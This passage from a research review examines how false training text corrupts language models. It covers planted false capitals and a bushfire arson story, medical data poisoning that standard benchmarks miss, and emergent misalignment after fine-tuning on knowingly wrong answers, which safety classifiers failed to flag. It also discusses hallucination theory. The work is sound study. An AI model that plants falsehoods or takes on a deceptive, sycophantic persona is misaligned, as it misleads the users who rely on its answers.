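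The false capital affected more answers when the model had to name the capital first. One model correctly answered "Chilean peso" when asked for the currency used in Chile's capital. When told to name the capital before answering, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions, answers followed the false capital 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it answered directly. The two prompts also differed in wording and permitted length, but the result suggests that a falsehood could cause errors in step-by-step answers even when direct answers are correct.

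A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of added false statements, the two smallest models preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. False training changed the 0.5B model's result from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, and 26 of those games came from these cases. For the 1.5B model, 12 of 18 such games did. In the 0.5B model, the true capital's average lead in these cases had shrunk from a factor of about 100 million per token to about 1.16, a change that a test recording only the preferred answer would not detect.

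Training on false statements also produced errors that had no obvious connection to the false fact. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but only 10.3 points came from picking the false capital more often. Other errors may have occurred because the model gave some answers that fit the true capital and some that fit the false one, a mixture that can match a third city best. The model may also have become worse at answering such questions in general.

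### Why correcting the fact did not repair the decisions

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to undo the damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on the true statements. In this experiment, the earlier false statements had replaced all the true ones about the chosen countries. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, it led the program to the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. A truthfully trained model that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

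The corrected model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random. It answered "true" to 50.1% of questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. It no longer acted on the false capitals, which the program picked in only 25 of 825 games. Some questions put the true and false capitals in the same group, so either belief would lead to the same answer. The model got only 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for the corrected control.

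Before the correction, the model trained on false capitals had reached the true capital in 81% to 94% of games, so in this experiment most of its decisions were sound until the correction disrupted them. Tian and Rizoiu instead conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions that depend on it, and they do not explain the disruption. Reversing strongly learned facts may require large changes to the model's parameters, which could interfere with its other abilities.

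The evidence for this effect is also narrow. Tian and Rizoiu planned nine combinations of model and type of fact, but dropped six because the models could not play the game well enough before any training on false statements. In two of the other three, some models trained on true statements also became unreliable during the later training. The remaining evidence comes from one small model, one type of fact and three runs.

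When the false statements were added alongside the true ones, correction did much less damage, and game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. This version is closer to a web corpus, where a hoax about a well-known subject rarely replaces every accurate page. Training on other text that did not mention the affected countries did not remove the falsehoods, and the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

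### A false story about bushfires

For a more realistic test, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts from January 2020 claiming that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

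The researchers trained a Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The model is called Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text and Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix. The misleading passages made up less than 2% of the training text. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, without including the false claim in any prompt.

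Models trained on the misleading posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson. Models trained on the corrected posts did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on neutral text in 1 of 36. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson. The effect varied between the three training runs on the misleading posts, which produced 2, 5 and 8 false assertions in 12 answers each.

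Seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave the number of people police had arrested as 13, 18 or 133. A developer who searched for 183 would miss more than half of the false answers.

To find out which part of the posts taught the model the false story, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages describing 24 arson arrests led to arrest claims in 58.3% of answers, and passages describing 183 arrests did so in 66.7%. Passages describing charges instead of arrests never did, whichever number they gave. These percentages come from only 12 answers per version, but the contrast appeared in all three runs. A curator who corrected the number but left the word "arrested" would have removed little of the false story.

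Models could also give the number 183 less often without leading to more accurate decisions. When asked how many people police had charged, models trained on the misleading posts said 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu applied two rules to each reply, checking whether the number exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. Fifteen of the 22 early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which also exceeds both limits, so the rules still gave wrong results. Across all 48 replies, the two rules gave 78 wrong results out of 96 early in training and 86 at the end.

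The corrected posts mostly kept models from telling the arrest story, but models trained on them still gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 narrative answers, about as often as models trained on the misleading posts. When asked for the number at the end of training, none of the models correctly answered 24. A model this small can learn the right account from accurate text without learning its details.

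### How much false text it takes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportion of false text in the training data. They trained four Qwen2.5 models on restatements of 52 familiar facts in several styles, including news reports and forum posts. Each fact had one plausible false version, so the errors were consistent. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer after training.

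| False share of the training text | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

The abstract of *Layer of Truth* gives a figure of 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text, but the detailed results support it only at 90% and above. The proportion of unclear answers changed little, so the false text mostly led the models to replace correct answers with false ones.

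The training text contained only restatements of the tested facts, so these percentages are not comparable to the share of falsehood in a whole web corpus. The balance of true and false statements about a particular subject probably matters more than the overall share. A few thousand false pages are a negligible part of the web, but they could be most of the pages about an obscure drug.

Research on medical misinformation fits this explanation. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a widely used training corpus. According to the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, false text amounting to 0.001% of the corpus increased harmful completions by 4.8%. In a corpus the size of DCLM, that share would be about 38 million tokens. The affected models scored the same as before on standard benchmarks.

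Tian and Rizoiu's results show how a benchmark can miss this kind of damage. After they trained Qwen3.5-9B on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, the model preferred the false location on all 12 of their direct tests. MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, has 14,042 questions, but only two explicitly ask where the spleen is. The model answered both correctly, and its overall score was only 0.2 points lower than that of a model trained on the correct anatomy.

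*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, another review, describes expert screening of an entire training corpus as impractical. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, though about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. The method needs no information about the training text, but it works only for claims the database covers.

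### Teaching a model to say what it does not believe

In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the second harm. They found that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow field could make it behave harmfully in unrelated ones, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Researchers measure it by asking the fine-tuned model questions on other subjects and counting the answers that a grading procedure classifies as misaligned, meaning that they reflect harmful aims or attitudes.

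Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked in *Knowingly Wrong* whether false but harmless answers could also have this effect. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and repeatedly make them worse. Another model then rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers used these ratings to build datasets at five levels of wrongness. The table gives examples from three levels.

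| Level | Arithmetic problem whose answer is 108 | Location of the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The ratings take account of the reasoning as well as the final answer, which is why 240 can count as more wrong than 324.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each dataset. With the arithmetic datasets, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. In all four domains, misalignment was greater when the original model had assigned less probability to the kind of wrong answer used in training. The models kept most of their general knowledge, so a general loss of ability does not alone explain the misaligned answers.

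Fine-tuning had different effects on three measures of what the model treats as true. When the fine-tuned model answered freely, its answers were about as wrong as those in its training data. When it chose from a list of answers, it still gave the true one the highest probability. A truthfulness probe was worse at distinguishing the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth, especially after training on the most wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between the measures internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

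### The same false fact presented in two ways

They then studied single facts, which are closer to the updates a developer might make. From a list of 20 facts, they kept 12 that the model firmly believed, such as Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. They produced two sets of answers for the false version of each fact. For the "instructed" set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which, for example, Britain had voted to remain, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

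Both sets taught the model to state the false fact. To measure how much it still believed the true one, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the scores that a truthfulness probe gave to true and false statements:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated statements.

A positive value means that the model still represents the true version as more true than the false one, and a negative value means that this order has reversed.

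Across the facts in the instructed set, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one collection of test questions and 0.77 on another. The Pluto fact was an exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. In the immersive set, surviving belief was negative for most facts, so according to the probe those models had largely accepted the falsehood.

The immersive set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. If the framing made no difference, this would happen by chance for 11 or more facts only about 0.3% of the time. The difference varied in size and was close to zero for three facts.

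Filters for harmful content did not distinguish the two sets. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of any set of false answers, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged most of the bad medical and financial advice used for comparison. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as dishonesty. The vectors responded to falsehood in both sets but did not predict which set would do more harm.

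### Does disbelief cause the misalignment?

The evidence linking a model's disbelief in its training answers to misalignment is largely correlational. In the first experiment, the answers that were further from the truth were also more absurd. An assistant that says the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico sounds as if it is mocking the questioner, while one that puts it in Madrid might be mistaken. The model may therefore have learned a general disregard for the user from the absurd answers, and its disbelief may only indicate how strange they were.

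The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the models trained on the most wrong answers were the most misaligned, even though the probe was worst at separating their wrong answers from the truth. In the second, the most misaligned models were those whose probe scores still clearly favoured the truth. The multiple-choice results support the internal-inconsistency explanation in the first experiment, but in the second that explanation relies on the probe. A convincing account needs a measure of belief that predicts misalignment in the same direction in both experiments.

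Another possible explanation for the multiple-choice results is that the model, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on free answers, did not apply what it learned to choosing from a list. Tian and Rizoiu's models preferred false capitals when completing sentences, but the false capitals had little effect on their answers to yes-or-no questions. A model can be inconsistent between formats in this way without asserting something it disbelieves.

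The models may also have learned from how sincere the writer seemed. The instructed set was generated with instructions to be wrong, while the model that wrote the immersive set had been told its claims were true. If a fine-tuned model can infer this difference from the answers, training on the instructed set could strengthen a persona that deceives people. The persona hypothesis would predict this effect. It would also explain the correlation with belief, because a falsehood is stronger evidence of deceit when the correct answer is well known.

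At the same level of surviving belief, the immersive set still tended to cause less misalignment, which favours this explanation over belief alone. However, there was no obvious common style of insincerity. A classifier based on word counts separated the two sets with 89.3% accuracy on facts it had trained on, but only 59.6% on a new fact, where guessing would give 50%. A large language model might still detect subtler signs.

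Sycophancy is another candidate. In a detailed comparison of seven facts, it was the only one of eight traits that was reliably stronger in the instructed set for every fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that their instruction demanded compliance, so this difference may come from how they produced the answers.

Some of the variation may also come from the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training questions and unrelated test questions. Such a general shift could spread bad behaviour without any conflict between what the model says and believes. It does not by itself explain why the instructed and immersive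 sets had different effects, since the models trained on them were tested with the same questions.

Researchers could test the role of belief more directly by training copies of a model to accept a false fact to different degrees, then fine-tuning all of them on the same instructed answers. If belief matters, the more a copy accepted the fact, the less misaligned it should become. To test the effect of sincerity, they could compare deliberate lies with honest mistakes that make the same claim, provided the model disbelieves both equally. The facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded would also be useful, because the model had no firm beliefs about them that false answers could contradict.

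### Choosing text when the model already has a view

The immersive set's coherent story led to less misalignment but made the model more likely to treat the falsehood as true. A conspiracy theorist who sincerely explains a whole imaginary world might therefore do more damage to a model's knowledge than a liar who asserts the same claim. Factuality curation would reject both writers, while truthfulness filtering would reject only the liar, so it might prevent some misalignment but let in the more persuasive falsehood.

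True statements might also cause misalignment if the model disbelieves them. Suppose a model has learned from old textbooks that ulcers come from stress, and a developer fine-tunes it on short answers that attribute them to bacteria. The model might learn to give the new answer while still representing the old one as true. A filter that keeps only claims the model already believes would avoid this conflict, but it would also prevent the model from learning the correct cause.

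Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this risk for model updates, but their experiments tested only false statements that contradicted true facts. If true updates carry the same risk, the immersive results suggest that developers should explain why the old view was wrong and what follows from the new one, instead of only training the model to repeat the conclusion. The ulcer update could describe how doctors found the bacterium and how patients responded to antibiotics.

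The experiments tested only Qwen and Gemma models, using fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They do not show whether false text has the same effect in pretraining, when a model may not yet have a belief to contradict. After fine-tuning, a developer can check whether the model both states and accepts the new fact, and can test its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Those tests would detect the broad misalignment in *Knowingly Wrong*, but could miss misalignment that only particular words or situations trigger.

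## Whether data or architecture decides factual reliability

Most of the experiments described so far changed a model's training text but not its architecture, the design of the network. They show that text matters, but not that it matters more than architecture. If it does, then among the corpora and architectures developers actually use, switching corpus should change the accuracy of a model's answers more than switching architecture. To test this, researchers would train every architecture on every corpus with the same computing budget, then compare the differences in accuracy between corpora with those between architectures.

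The claim has to exclude extreme cases, because some architectures fail on any corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because both end in "out of". If it can choose only between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time, however good its training text is.

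### Why comparing released models does not help

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of data or architecture on factual reliability. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, if the 70-billion-parameter Llama beats the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the cause could be its training text, its architecture or its size. Developers also differ in how they use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

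Even two models from one family are hard to compare. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.9%. The larger model may store more than 1.3 times as many facts, the ratio of the two scores, because the test may contain many easy questions that both models answer.

### Changing the corpus and the architecture separately

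Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, came closest to the experiment that the claim requires. They trained two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba, with about 420 million parameters each, on FineWeb-Edu, on C4 and on a version of the Pile, a mixed collection, without copyrighted text. Llama is a transformer, which attends to every earlier token, whereas Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size summary at each token. Including published models, they analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

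For each checkpoint, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on test questions. Checkpoints from the same training set-up fell close to a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses the set-up could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. The curve describes how far skill at predicting general text carries over to the questions. Changing the corpus moved it substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, moved it only a little. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimisation settings made almost no difference.

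The table shows losses on test questions after about 8 billion tokens of training, where lower is better. The average covers five question sets, including ARC-Easy.

| Training corpus | Mamba, average | Llama, average | Mamba, ARC-Easy | Llama, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 | 5.27 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | 4.70 | 4.68 | 6.07 | 5.96 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 | 6.34 | 6.25 |

Switching the corpus changed the average by up to 0.87, while switching the architecture changed it by at most 0.16. The averages slightly understate how much architecture matters. On ARC-Easy, Mamba beat Llama by 0.46 when both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, and Llama's own results varied by only slightly more, 0.52, across the three corpora.

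The curves compare models that predict general text equally well, so they also leave out how much computing each architecture needs to get there. One architecture may need much less than another, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to choose an architecture for its training efficiency. A developer with a fixed budget could then reach a lower loss, and probably more accurate answers, by changing the architecture alone.

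### What loss leaves out

The loss on a test question depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer. Suppose one model assigns the correct answer a probability of 30% and a popular misconception 60%, while another assigns the correct answer 20% and spreads the rest over many errors at 5% each. The first model has the lower loss (1.20 against 1.61, using natural logarithms), but only the second model's most probable answer is correct. A model also can't lower its loss by declining to answer when it doesn't know. In one of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' runs, Mamba never did better than chance on a harder set of science questions, although the curve fitted its losses well.

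The test questions covered common sense and school or academic subjects, and none came from TruthfulQA. The three corpora differ in subject and style, and nobody measured how accurate they are. Because FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, it probably resembles the test questions more than C4 does. The experiment is good evidence that the corpus matters more than the architecture for this kind of question, but it does not show that the corpus's accuracy made the difference.

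Results that bear more directly on truth are more mixed. Gao and colleagues trained ordinary models with 1.6 billion parameters on three corpora, and their TruthfulQA scores differed by less than five points. In Krestnikov's experiments, varying the pattern of errors changed the correct answer's share of the probability by about ten points, while varying the architecture changed it by about six. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network needed normalisation to separate true from false, but all mainstream architectures include some form of normalisation, so it cannot explain differences between them.

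### Common facts and rarer ones

Counting stored facts avoids some of the problems with loss. Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented biographies to compare the architectures of GPT-2 (with a modern method of encoding word positions), Llama and Mistral. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, all three stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. So did versions of GPT-2 with smaller or no MLP layers, which process each token separately.

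When each fact appeared 100 times in training, GPT-2 stored about one bit per parameter, and Llama and Mistral stored 1.3 times less. In further tests, Allen-Zhu and Li traced the shortfall to the gated MLP, a variant in which one set of values scales another, and found it less stable and harder to train. At these rates, a model with 7 billion parameters would store about 14 billion bits of common knowledge with any of the architectures, but only 7 billion bits of rarer knowledge with GPT-2's and about 5.4 billion with Llama's.

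A factor of 1.3 can matter to users, since Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it could be the difference between 90% and 70% accuracy. It would be easy to miss in ordinary benchmarks, where an earlier study found that gated MLPs raised accuracy by about 1%. An architecture can do better on average while storing fewer moderately rare facts, and an average loss like the one Mayilvahanan and colleagues used could hide this.

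The corpus still made a much larger difference than the architecture did in the same experiments. Junk text cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of up to 20, and reducing the appearances of each fact from 1,000 to 100 halved it. This comparison depends on how much the researchers varied each factor, and a corpus with less junk would have done less harm. But they compared architectures that developers do choose between, and that choice had little or no effect.

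### Larger models and popular errors

Size is separate from architecture, since a developer can enlarge a model without changing its design. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model's capacity for knowledge grew in proportion to its number of parameters, so a larger model should know more. Yet in 2021, larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that when performance worsens with model size, the trend can reverse in still larger models. They tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, on eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that collected tasks on which larger models had done worse. As model size increased, performance fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

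One task tests whether models make a logical error common among people. Accuracy fell from 100% at 1 billion parameters to 0% at 8 billion, then recovered to 57.7% at 62 billion and 76.0% at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can detect the tempting wrong answer but cannot yet disregard it. They call this explanation speculative. The 1-billion-parameter model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the fall at 8 billion may not be due to size alone.

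TruthfulQA was not one of the eleven tasks, but Wei and colleagues cited it as an earlier example of a reversal and reproduced a graph from the BigBench project. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which describes the competition's results, reports a reversal in the opposite direction, on a task where models improved with size and then got worse.

Lin and colleagues reported in January 2025 that larger models no longer did worse on TruthfulQA. The models they tested had much more training after pretraining than those of 2021, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces common misconceptions. Nobody has shown that size alone would have ended the trend.

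### How a corpus without errors still produces them

A third factor is what training and testing reward. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce false statements with any architecture, even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test it on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. Then

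error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A well-calibrated model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

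The share of facts that appear only once in a corpus can be used to estimate how often a model can only guess. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 20%, as an estimate of the chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new. If users ask about the same range of people, about 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. Even a model that has memorised all 100 million statements can only guess at these birthdays, and it will be right about once in 365 attempts.

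Kalai and colleagues make this precise for facts with no pattern that a model could learn. If s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. In the example, with perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With only a million statements and the same 20% share, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate.

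*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved false statements in some cases. This worked by making the model less well calibrated, as the formula would predict.

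### Objections to the argument

Under this argument, removing every error from a corpus would not be enough, but the corpus still matters. A developer can lower the share of facts that appear only once by adding more text about the same people. Clean text can fail because it covers or repeats too little, and a filter that deletes duplicates or discards most pages could make this worse.

Many facts also follow patterns, unlike birthdays. A model that has never read which language a particular French politician speaks can still make a good guess. An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumed that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) examines this and other assumptions, and notes that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, unless a further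 assumption is made about the probabilities of facts.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes a proof that the probability of errors can come arbitrarily close to zero, given suitable training and enough high-quality text. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' result if users keep asking the kinds of question that the corpus covers, since facts seen only once would become rare. More text helps less when users ask about people and events that no one has written about.

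Finally, a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. But it would be badly calibrated as a model of human text, because people seldom write about a subject only to say that they know nothing about it.

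### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but most tests discourage this. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. Under ordinary scoring, the guesser gets 64 points and the other model gets 60. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would lower the guesser's score to 28 and leave the other model's at 60.

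Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating in each question how confident a model must be before answering, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If a correct answer earns one point, a 75% threshold requires a penalty of three points. The paper gives two, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

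They argue from incentives that benchmarks keep models guessing, but they don't test this by training models under both kinds of scoring. Kang and colleagues' smaller experiment supports the argument, since their model guessed when refusals were penalized as much as errors. But developers do not train only for benchmarks. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning from human ratings on false statements as still debated.

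### How often current models are right, wrong or silent

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of 6,000 difficult factual questions for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test penalises errors by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, and a refusal counts as zero. In November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three of the models tested scored above zero.

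Scores have risen quickly since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the scores probably understate the progress since 2025. Models scored almost the same on public and private questions, so memorising the public ones does not seem to explain the gains.

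Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly, more than any other model, but did not have the highest net score. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Carbon's rate is 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly.

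Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis lists a lower hallucination rate, 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This very small model must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it did not get right.

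Some of the progress came from fewer wrong answers rather than more knowledge. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis recorded a net score of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 33 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The share of correct answers hardly changed, at 56% and 55%, so wrong answers must have fallen from about 40% to 22%. Knowledge has improved too. Fable 5.1 later answered 67% of the same questions correctly.

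### What undisclosed training data hides

The change between the two Gemini models is consistent with training that rewards refusals, but different pretraining text, a different architecture or instructions added when the model runs could also have caused it. The scores are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Developers' own documents do little to settle whether data or architecture decides factual reliability. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model's hallucinations are down and summarises Google's description of its training as the usual variety of data sources and typical methods. A description this general leaves out how much of the text Google filtered, whether it checked any claims and what it rewarded in later training.

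Outside explanations are therefore partly guesswork. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4, which had the most correct answers as of November 2025, may have benefited from its parameter count and pretraining compute. But large models do not reliably get good net scores. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that some models with strong general abilities did poorly because they gave so many wrong answers, while the older Llama-3.1-405B did well.

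The best evidence that data matters more than architecture comes from experiments with models under a billion parameters and with invented facts. Results from current products are consistent with this conclusion, but can't confirm it while their training text is secret. A developer could distinguish some of the causes without publishing its training text by testing the same pretrained model before and after each later stage of training, and reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.
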